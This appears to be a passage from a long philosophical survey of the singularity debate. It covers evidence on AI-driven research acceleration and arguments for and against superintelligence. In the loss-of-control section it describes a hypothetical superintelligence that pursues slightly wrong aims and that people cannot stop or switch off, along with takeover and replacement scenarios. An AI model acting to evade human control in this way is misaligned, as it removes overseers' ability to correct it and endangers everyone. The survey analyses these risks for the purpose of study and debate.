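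Early observations are weak evidence of which case we are in. At t = 0.5, I reaches 1.63 with k = 0.9 and 1.67 with k = 1.1, a difference that no existing test of AI could detect reliably. At t = 10, I is 1,024 with k = 0.9 and infinite with k = 1.1. People who agree on everything observed so far can therefore make completely different predictions.

The history of hardware is less discouraging for proponents than it first appears. At one doubling every two years, hardware doubled about twenty-one and a half times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold. Each doubling therefore took about 14 per cent more effort than the last, which companies supplied by hiring people and spending money. If machines did the research instead, and twice as much hardware let them do twice as much of it, the supply of effort would grow much faster than the need for it, and progress would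 accelerate. If doubling the hardware let them do only 5 per cent more, progress would slow down. This simple calculation ignores factories and energy, but it shows that an explosion is possible even when ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on how much extra research ability each improvement brings, so Thorstad's point about hardware and intelligence matters more than his better-known point about ideas.

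Another reader of Harris's summary made a related reply, citing work by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on how growth could become hyperbolic even with strongly diminishing returns to innovation. The result requires AI to do most economically useful work, and greater output to pay for more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that it concerns a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that it never presents diminishing returns as decisive. That is fair, since the paper requires only an argument strong enough to outweigh its reasons for doubt. But the defender conceded that a proponent can overcome diminishing returns by assuming correspondingly stronger growth, and the question is then whether that assumption is true.

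Another critic objected that the bottlenecks are not separate, because a developer who is short of data can use computing power to produce more, or look for algorithms that need less. This helps when one input can replace another, but data cannot replace a missing power station. A further complaint was that Thorstad does not make clear what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would change his mind. One answer would be to measure the strength of the feedback, which economists have now tried to do.

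### Whether AI progress sustains itself

AI can improve quickly without contributing anything to its own improvement. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. For part of that time, the leading laboratories also doubled or tripled their staff each year, and the total supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Progress that depends on staff and chips growing this fast will slow when they no longer do.

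Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about **self-sustaining acceleration**, meaning that progress speeds up even if staff and computing power stay constant. This requires a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms to make further improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, so k in the equation above must be greater than 1. They find two routes for this feedback. Existing algorithms can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms can produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first route on its own gives a value well below 1. Some people hope, and others fear, that capable AI will make up the difference.

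Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch index to estimate that each additional point of capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent for the feedback loop to sustain itself. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. The loop was therefore not sustaining itself, although they think it has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon. Naam, writing in the same month, thought that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Both calculations favour the sceptic, but the margin is much smaller for Cunningham and colleagues, whose threshold is only about 1.7 times their estimate of the actual gain.

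Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose a system has two parts that initially use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Perfecting that part doubles the efficiency of the whole system, and then progress stops. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but not at most of the work the economy needs.

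Naam's evidence concerns how much research AI can do by itself. According to figures published by OpenAI, its models succeeded without help on 86 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about fifteen minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 80 per cent on tasks of three hours. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different, but the gap is so large that a benchmark result is a poor guide to how well a model does research. His figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet run the loop alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an assistant that needs constant supervision can still make its supervisor much faster.

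By Anthropic's own measure, in a chart that Naam discusses, the company's models collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of its research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. There was already reason for caution about the company's evidence about itself, because in May METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

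METR then examined the company's internal data from August to October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important new evidence against the sceptics. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but considers this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

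AI progress at Anthropic therefore appears to be feeding itself to some extent, but a doubled pace does not mean that it is sustaining itself. Suppose that more chips and staff would bring one unit of progress a year on their own, and that each unit speeds up research enough to bring r further units. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is less than 1.

With r = ½, the pace doubles and then stays there. The sum grows without limit only when r reaches 1. On this simplified picture, the estimates of Cunningham and colleagues put r at roughly 9/15, or 0.6, which would eventually multiply the pace by 2.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is well below that, so both studies can be right even though they seem to support opposite conclusions.

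Outsiders cannot check METR's result properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make checking harder and says that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It also warned that the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks accelerates progress further.

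Anthropic's position has changed as well. Its safety policy includes a threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company says it does not think the model meets this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are consistent, since the first is about a particular model and the second is largely a forecast. But nobody can now cite Anthropic as finding that a doubling is still some way off.

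Some well-known researchers take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. On 28 September, more than twenty of them published "What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?" They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, a single organisation could run the equivalent of millions of leading researchers, according to *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים* ("Millions of digital researchers"), a report from the Israeli news outlet Srugim. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has made the same argument. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he estimates that only "double digits" of top human researchers produce today's biggest innovations, and suggests that capabilities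 might increase a thousandfold in one year.

How much a million digital researchers could achieve depends on how much computing power they need, because they would have to share the same chips. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. The workforce argument is therefore strong if cleverness can largely replace experiments. Otherwise, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure how far cleverness can replace experiments, and it was inconclusive.

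Writers also disagree about whether success in AI research would carry over to other fields. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted at length in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI systems have suddenly become very good. The results of AI research are checkable, and much of the work consists of very persistently combining known ideas. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that general superintelligence would soon follow automated AI research. He argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without encountering them, and that encountering problems in the wider world is slow and costly. A laboratory's systems could then improve explosively at coding while learning medicine or diplomacy at an ordinary pace.

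### How sceptical forecasts have fared

Some cautious forecasts have already failed. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. If METR's estimate is even roughly right, Greenblatt's forecast was too low. In September, Naam could find no sign that AI progress was accelerating. Two months later METR had found one, mainly because it could see results from models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi acknowledges, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate has otherwise not changed.

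The optimists' forecasts have a mixed record too. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid self-improvement, predicted that by July 2026 leading systems would complete tasks of about eleven hours with 80 per cent reliability. Naam compares this with OpenAI's research tasks and puts it about forty-four times too high, although the tasks are not the same. The scenario's forecast for the speed of research seems to have been too low, since thezvi puts the doubling of that speed several months ahead of its timeline.

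The sceptics' best-supported claim is that AI cannot yet do AI research alone. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Noahpinion's summary of work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also reports that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last, as one would expect if good ideas are becoming harder to find. But these claims are about the present, and METR reported "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

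Nothing has yet decisively tested Landgrebe and Smith's "never" or Thorstad's claim that growth would slow somewhere on the way to minds many orders of magnitude beyond ours. A doubled pace over one year is little evidence of whether growth can continue that far. Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks will be tested sooner. METR saw no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic within twelve months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in this conclusion.

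## Arguments that a singularity should be avoided

The question of whether superintelligence would be good matters mainly to people who think it might arrive. Many of them conclude that we should avoid it, for very different reasons. Some of these reasons count against any singularity, while others count only against one that comes too soon or without proper safeguards. The difference is easy to overlook because a person who wants no singularity ever and a person who wants a better prepared one would both oppose starting today.

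### Replacement by a more capable species

Anissimov's main example of a desirability objection was the worry that a more intelligent species might replace us. This argument has three premises, each of which can be disputed.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Species rarely survive competition with a superior rival. | The pattern comes from natural selection, which did not shape machines. |
| Superintelligent machines would be a superior rival. | They might want to help us, or people might merge with them. |
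| It would be terrible if they took our place. | Good enough successors would be no loss. |

If all three premises hold, people should not create such machines.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quotes a version of the first premise from the roboticist Hans Moravec. When the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, northern placental mammals with only slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

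Anissimov and Mijic accept that history supports the worry, and point to what humans are already doing to other animals. They answer that machines need not inherit our motives. Looking down on the weak is an emotion, they argue, and we have it because oppressing the weak was often an advantage in natural selection. They give vegans as an example of humans who overcome it. A designed mind could have a deep and stable empathy from the start and, without our evolutionary history, would have no special urge to discard it. If the singularity began with enhanced people instead, the enhancers could start with the most compassionate.

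This is a reasonable answer to the fear of cruel machines, but Moravec's mechanism doesn't require cruelty. Placental mammals outcompeted marsupials without malice, and a robot industry could price people out of the electricity market in the same way. Although a single carefully made machine has no evolutionary past, selection begins again if many firms copy and modify machines and make the most copies of those that earn the most. Any empathy that costs money then becomes a handicap. Anissimov and Mijic see part of the difficulty, since they want the first superintelligent beings to wish to preserve their empathy in later versions of themselves. That condition is demanding. If each generation passed on its empathy with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that it lasted a hundred generations would be about 37 per cent.

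Anissimov and Mijic treat the replacement argument as an objection to an unguided singularity, and they would welcome one that began with empathetic machines. The argument applies to every singularity only if one thinks that no design could survive the competition, or that humans ought to remain the most capable species whatever the newcomers are like.

### Loss of control

A machine that was not competing with us at all could still do enormous harm if its aims differed slightly from the ones its makers intended. The argument is:

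1. A superintelligence could get what it aims at, whatever people did to stop it.
2. Nobody knows how to give it exactly the aims that people intend.
3. Aims that are only slightly wrong, pursued with that much ability, lead to disaster.
4. Building a superintelligence with present knowledge would therefore lead to disaster.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend this conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that they regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom, and as far worse than a death sentence on all of humanity. He adds that Americans live for about 22 years on average after an initial death sentence, and that the state eventually carries out only 16 per cent of these sentences.

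The natural objection to the first step is that people could switch the machine off, but Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, described how that safeguard could fail without any rebellion. Kurzweil reprinted the passage in a book, and Joy was disturbed to find some merit in it. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. This version of the argument doesn't depend on the machines having faulty aims, since people could lose control of a machine that was doing what they originally asked.

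Anissimov and Mijic would object to the second step, because they think designers can build in empathy. Joy had less confidence in designers. After twenty years of failing to make computers as reliable as he wanted, he concluded that people tend to overestimate their design abilities. His experience was with hand-written software, whereas the developers of a trained system cannot even write in an aim and then check that it is there. Whether anyone could still build a safe version is a question of feasibility.

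The third step is the hardest to believe. People's aims also differ slightly from one another's, and the usual result is an argument, not a catastrophe. The reply is that a superintelligence would search through far more possible actions than a person can, and a simple model shows why that might matter. Suppose the machine gives each possible action a score,

S = V + E,

where V is the action's real value to people and E is the error in the machine's aims. Among ten actions, the one with the highest score will probably be fairly good. Among billions, the machine will find the actions with the most extreme errors. If V and E are independent and follow the same bell curve, half of the winning score is still real value on average, so more searching goes on helping people. But if errors are occasionally enormous, far larger than real values ever are, the winning score will be nearly all error,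 and the action will be no better for people than one chosen at random. It could be much worse if extreme actions tend to use up things that people need.

The argument depends on how large the rare errors are, and nobody has been able to measure them because no such machine exists. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt that doom is almost certain, but a poor reason to build one.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares oppose only a singularity that comes too soon, despite their book's title. Bostrom notes that their proposed ban has no end date, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

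### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy's own argument covers genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. He worried about self-replication in all three. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a tiny robot might copy itself and spread. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so that small groups and even individuals could cause mass destruction.

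Joy then argued by elimination. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and we might take our problems with us. Defensive shields would not be ready in time, and would be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. For instance, a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere could start attacking it. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

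Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to the premise that people can tell which technologies to give up. In excerpts from Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observes that we still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance, so we can hardly make such judgements in advance. This is a fair point about cars, but Joy was worried about extinction. We can judge extinction to be bad without carefully weighing costs and benefits, though it is difficult to know which research would lead to it.

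Kurzweil (2000) rejected the premise about shields in *Promise and Peril*. He pointed out that computer viruses were already artificial self-replicators, and that defences against them had kept the damage below 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He expected an even more vigorous response to replicators that could kill people. But engineers can repair a computer network after a bad infection and learn from their mistakes, whereas nobody would survive to do so if a replicator destroyed the biosphere.

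He had better arguments against relinquishment itself. He asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. He also argued that giving up broad fields would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on dangerous expertise. He saw nanotechnology as the result of a trend towards smaller things in every branch of engineering, so there was no single project to close.

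The philosopher Max More objected that relinquishment would need broad coercion. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he calls voluntary agreement among six billion people a utopian fantasy, and says that adding enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Joy conceded that enforcement would require inspections like those for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. But Kurzweil's alternative also included computer-assisted surveillance by the police. If the dangers are as great as Joy and Kurzweil believed, some intrusion looks hard to avoid, and the two disagreed mainly about how much research to restrict.

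Joy's best precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, followed by an international treaty in 1972. It shows that a powerful country can give up a technology it could have developed. It is much weaker evidence that everyone will comply, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy's other example, a proposal by American officials after the Second World War to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, counts against him, because the United Nations never adopted the plan and an arms race began within a few years.

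Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree not to make replicators that could survive in the natural environment, or would design them to need instructions from a secure central server, so they could not multiply on their own. According to More, careful developers would follow such rules and careless ones would not. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster to defend themselves. If their rivals reason the same way, however, all sides will speed up without becoming safer.

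Kurzweil's rules are aimed at an unguided singularity, but Joy's objection goes further. He said that a species that agreed on what it wanted could better decide what to give up, but he doubted that a person whose mind had moved into a machine would still be human, and he thought near immortality was the wrong utopia. His argument is close to a case against any singularity, at least one involving robots that could succeed us.

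### Risk without consent

Before the first atomic test in 1945, Edward Teller's calculations suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation reduced the chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and the physicists went ahead. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, hardly any of whom knew about the risk, so the expected number of deaths was roughly 7,000.

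The argument from consent holds that it would be wrong for a few AI companies to build a superintelligence, because doing so would put everyone's life at risk. On this view, nobody may put other people's lives at serious risk without their consent, or at least the authority to decide for them, and the companies have neither.

People constantly impose risks on each other, for example by driving, so the principle must be limited to serious risks. It also cannot require everyone's consent, because then a single person could veto anything. Bostrom's work suggests another difficulty. If superintelligence could cure diseases, halting its development would also lead to deaths, and nobody has asked the patients whether they consent to a halt. Defenders of the argument can answer that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is a common but not universal moral view. A company might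 claim that its government's permission gives it enough authority, but this claim is weaker outside the country, since no government can consent on behalf of foreigners.

Consent is especially important here because the same gamble can be good for one person and bad for another. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would add twenty years to every life, and that failure would kill everyone at once. Someone with ten years left can expect to live longer if the chance of failure, x, satisfies

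(1 − x) × 30 > 10,

which means any risk below about 67 per cent. For someone with sixty years left, the limit is 25 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, an old man would be acting sensibly for himself and appallingly towards his grandchildren. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about selfishness. In its model, a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. A developer's willingness to run the risk himself is therefore no evidence that the rest of us should.

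The argument opposes a singularity that nobody authorised, but not one that people had freely chosen.

### Concentrated power

Kaczynski considered two possibilities: humans might lose control of the machines, or a tiny elite might keep control of them. In the second case, the elite would no longer need anyone else's work, so everyone else would become a useless burden. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, while a more humane one might lower the birth rate until the masses died out.

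The argument assumes that whoever controls a superintelligence could do without everyone else, and that people with such power would abuse it or could not be trusted with it. Its conclusion is that nobody should create that power. Pope Leo XIV has a similar concern. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026).

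Kurzweil would dispute the assumption that the power would stay in a few hands. In 2000 he credited computing and communications with a general trend towards democracy, because they gave individuals more power. But he acknowledged that they also empowered people's destructive impulses, which was what Joy feared. Spreading a powerful technology widely makes tyranny harder but mass murder by a lone fanatic easier, and restricting it does the reverse. Anyone who objects to the singularity because of one of these dangers should therefore explain how they would deal with the other.

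Better alignment would not help much either, and could make matters worse. Unlike the loss-of-control argument, the argument from power is based on the assumption that machines will do what their owners want, and do it very well. Anissimov and Mijic recognised that a civilisation with immense power would still have to decide what to do with it, but said only that some combination of human and machine intelligence might bring us closer to an answer. The argument from power is therefore an objection to an unguided singularity, and the guidance needed is political. For a critic who thinks that no institution could safely hold such power, it is an objection to any singularity.

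### Purpose and dignity

Kaczynski also imagined an elite of "soft-hearted liberals" who would look after everyone's physical needs and see that everyone had a wholesome hobby. Life would be so purposeless that the authorities would have to engineer people, biologically or psychologically, to put up with it. The engineered people might be happy, but they would be no freer than domestic animals.

One unusual objection to a singularity applies even if nothing goes wrong in the ordinary sense. It holds that a good life requires people to do things that matter, that superintelligent machines would do all such things better, and that a world with them would therefore lack something essential even if everyone in it were healthy and rich. Joy traces the first premise to the Greeks, who defined happiness as the exercise of vital powers along lines of excellence in a life that gives them scope.

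It is less clear that the machines would leave us nothing worthwhile to do. People still play chess although programs beat them all, and parents don't hand over their children to whoever would be best at raising them. But chess has always been a game, whereas the point of medical research is to cure people, so a researcher whose work becomes a hobby has lost something that a chess player has not. Danny Hillis, a computer designer whom Joy consulted about merging with robots, said that the changes would come gradually and we would get used to them. He may be right, but domestic animals are also used to their lives, and Kaczynski would have thought that our getting used to the changes proved his point.

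Religious writers object on the grounds of human dignity. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, bases a person's dignity on being made in the image of God rather than on any particular ability. The Imago Dei objection rests on the same doctrine, but the argument here makes no claim about what machines can do. Even a machine that outperformed every human at every task would not reduce anyone's dignity. The danger is that people will begin to value each other by performance and treat those who perform worse as worth less. Leo XIV signed his encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to the treatment of industrial workers. The date suggests that he sees AI as a similar problem.

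The argument from purpose applies to any singularity in which machines take over all the important work, even if it is perfectly safe. It is weaker against Kurzweil's version, in which people merge with the machines and do the work themselves. The argument from dignity is about how people treat each other, so it could apply to today's uses of AI and wouldn't necessarily rule out a singularity in which everyone was treated with respect.

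### The cost of delay

Anyone who wants to avoid or postpone a singularity has to consider what people would lose by waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between a dangerous operation and a condition that will eventually be fatal.

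His simplest calculation supposes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, around 0.07 per cent a year, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

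which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. More generally, the limit is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m is the yearly death rate and q the quality of life, with 0 for the time before superintelligence and 1 for the time after it.

The 97 per cent limit depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only twenty years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if it also made life twice as good. If ordinary medicine could raise the average to 200 years without superintelligence, the limit would fall from 97 to 86 per cent. Someone who takes "almost certain doom" to mean 99 per cent can accept Bostrom's calculation and still refuse to launch. His argument has much more force against people who think the risk is one in ten and conclude that we should never go ahead.

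The choice is rarely between now and never, since waiting may make the launch safer. Bostrom adds this to his model, and a simplified version gives the main idea. With 40 years left on average, a person's chance of dying in any one year is about 2.5 per cent. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent:

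| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of its current level | at once | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | after about 9 years | about 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | after about 4 years | about 3 per cent |

The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom's fuller model has the same pattern, usually with delays of less than ten years, but in that model it is best never to launch if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls. Giving less weight to years in the distant future generally makes the best delay longer. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before its full release. Although he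 defends speed, he still opposes a singularity that comes months or years too soon.

All of this counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom's earlier *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers everyone who might ever live and reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. But the universe will last so long that a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of them. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, enough to justify a delay of ten million years.

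The two papers are consistent because they address different questions. Together they show that the case for hurrying depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom is open about this. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he left out important factors that a final judgement would have to include. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom denies that counting only existing people is the correct approach or the one he would endorse overall. These qualifications may not satisfy his critics. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and lists his own chances of reaching 65 among the things at stake. Under Bostrom's formula, the case for the gamble is even stronger for a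 man of that age than for a younger one, so Haggstrom's reaction shows that people may reject the formula's estimate of the risk, or its values, without having misunderstood it.

### Machines as successors

Nearly all of these arguments assume that the end of humanity would be a disaster, an assumption some writers don't share. Moravec expected robots to succeed us, and his book *Mind Children* presents them as our descendants. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive and surpass them. Joy replied that such robots would in no sense be our children, and that we might well lose our humanity along the way.

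More's view is a milder version of Moravec's. Writing for the Extropy Institute, he said that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved our chances of surviving. He cared more about knowledge and overcoming human limits than about survival alone. However, he didn't want machines to push people aside, and hoped that humans would absorb the new technology until there was no longer any "us" and "them". He also described ageing and death as a serial extinction that humanity suffers one person at a time. Bostrom made a similar argument about delay a quarter of a century later.

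Defenders of succession, in which machines replace humans, need to show that human life is valuable because of something like thought, feeling, love or curiosity, rather than membership of our species, and that machines could have at least as much of it as we do. Together, these premises imply that a world of flourishing machines without humans might be as good as ours, or better. This would make a peaceful handover acceptable, but it wouldn't excuse killing anyone, however valuable the successors were.

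The second premise depends partly on whether machines can be conscious, not only on values. Joy's essay begins with a conversation in which Kurzweil told the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because the robots could not be conscious. If he was right about consciousness, a civilisation of machines might contain nobody who could enjoy anything, and most defenders of succession would presumably lose their enthusiasm.

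Suppose that both sides of the debate expect superintelligent machines in 2050. They also agree that the machines will be conscious, happy and kind, and that people will live long, comfortable lives among them, with fewer and fewer choosing to have children, until the last human dies peacefully some centuries later. One side regards this as the worst thing that could happen, and the other as a successful inheritance. No experiment or better forecast could settle the matter, because they already agree on what will happen and disagree about whether it matters that the survivors are human.

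## Whether one kind of objection makes the other pointless

People who are sure that superintelligence will never arrive, or that nothing can stop it, may see no point in discussing whether it would be good. Others argue both that it is infeasible and that it would be undesirable, and their opponents suspect them of relying on incompatible claims.

### Holding both objections at once

A critic can consistently believe that superintelligence will not happen and that it would be bad if it did. Suppose she gives it a 5 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. She thinks superintelligence is unlikely and would probably be bad, and she puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent. A listener who hears only that it would probably be bad may think she is predicting disaster.

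The combination becomes unsound when the second objection relies on something that would have to be false for superintelligence to exist. A critic might argue that nobody will build a superintelligence because machines cannot understand what people mean, and then add that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it would follow our instructions without understanding what we meant. By his first argument, any superintelligence that did exist would have to understand what people mean, so he needs another reason to fear it.

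The critic could find another reason in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of reasons for dismissing the dangers of AI. One of those reasons is that a truly capable system would not make stupid mistakes about what we want. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answers that a system could be very good at achieving goals without sharing ours. If the critic replaces his old reason with Yampolskiy's answer, he can keep both objections.

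A critic who thinks the idea of superintelligence is contradictory can no more say how such a thing would behave than he can describe a round square. This makes it harder for him to argue that it would be undesirable. Someone who merely expects engineers to fail can still say how a superintelligence would behave if they succeeded.

People can also switch between the two objections as they argue. A critic might say that superintelligence is impossible, then, after hearing a good reply, say that it would be awful anyway. When asked which precautions he would support, he says that none are necessary because superintelligence is impossible. One can test his sincerity by asking what he would support if there were a one in ten chance that he was wrong about that. Some developers face a similar question. Yampolskiy quotes Stuart Russell, who compares certain AI researchers to a bus driver who heads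 for a cliff as fast as he can and assures his passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first.

In 1950 Alan Turing described a cruder mixture of the two objections, which he called "heads in the sand". It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing thought this argument too insubstantial to need refuting. An event's dreadfulness is no evidence that it is physically impossible, but when the event depends on what people do, their dread may help to prevent it.

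### Whether improbability makes the moral question idle

In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the question of whether AI will transform society "analytically prior" to the question of whether it will help or harm us. This is clearly true in one sense, since a transformation that never happens has no effects to judge. But people often have to decide how to respond to a possible danger before they know whether it is real.

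A simple calculation shows how much the probability matters. A precaution is worth its cost if

p × q × f × L > cost,

where p is the chance that superintelligence arrives in the period, q is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, f is the share of that risk which the precaution removes, and L is the loss. Let q be 5 per cent, f be 10 per cent and L be 8 billion lives. These inputs are only illustrative, as is the last column, which supposes that society will pay a million dollars to save a life.

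| p | Expected lives saved | Most that the precaution should cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4 million | $4 trillion |
| 1 per cent | 400,000 | $400 billion |
| 0.1 per cent | 40,000 | $40 billion |

Someone who lowers p by a factor of a hundred should lower the budget by the same factor. That is a good argument against an expensive precaution, but even at 0.1 per cent it is no argument against a research programme that costs a few hundred million dollars and actually removes a tenth of the risk. Chalmers asks only for thought, which costs little money, when he writes that even a small chance of a singularity is reason enough to think hard about it.

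Improbability also reduces some of the costs. Suppose the precaution is a ban on superintelligence, and that a ban would sacrifice benefits worth B if superintelligence were otherwise going to arrive. It would also have costs C that people bear in any case, such as paying inspectors and losing useful research on ordinary AI. The ban is worthwhile if

p × (q × f × L − B) > C.

A sceptic who puts p close to zero must therefore think that a ban would prevent little harm and sacrifice few of the promised benefits. His best argument against the ban is C. If the benefits B exceed the harm prevented, the ban is a mistake however likely superintelligence is.

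q is the hardest number to find. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that experts give higher figures for catastrophes that include a permanent loss of control. If those forecasters had already allowed for the possibility that superintelligence never arrives, multiplying their answer by p would count that possibility twice, and the table would understate the danger.

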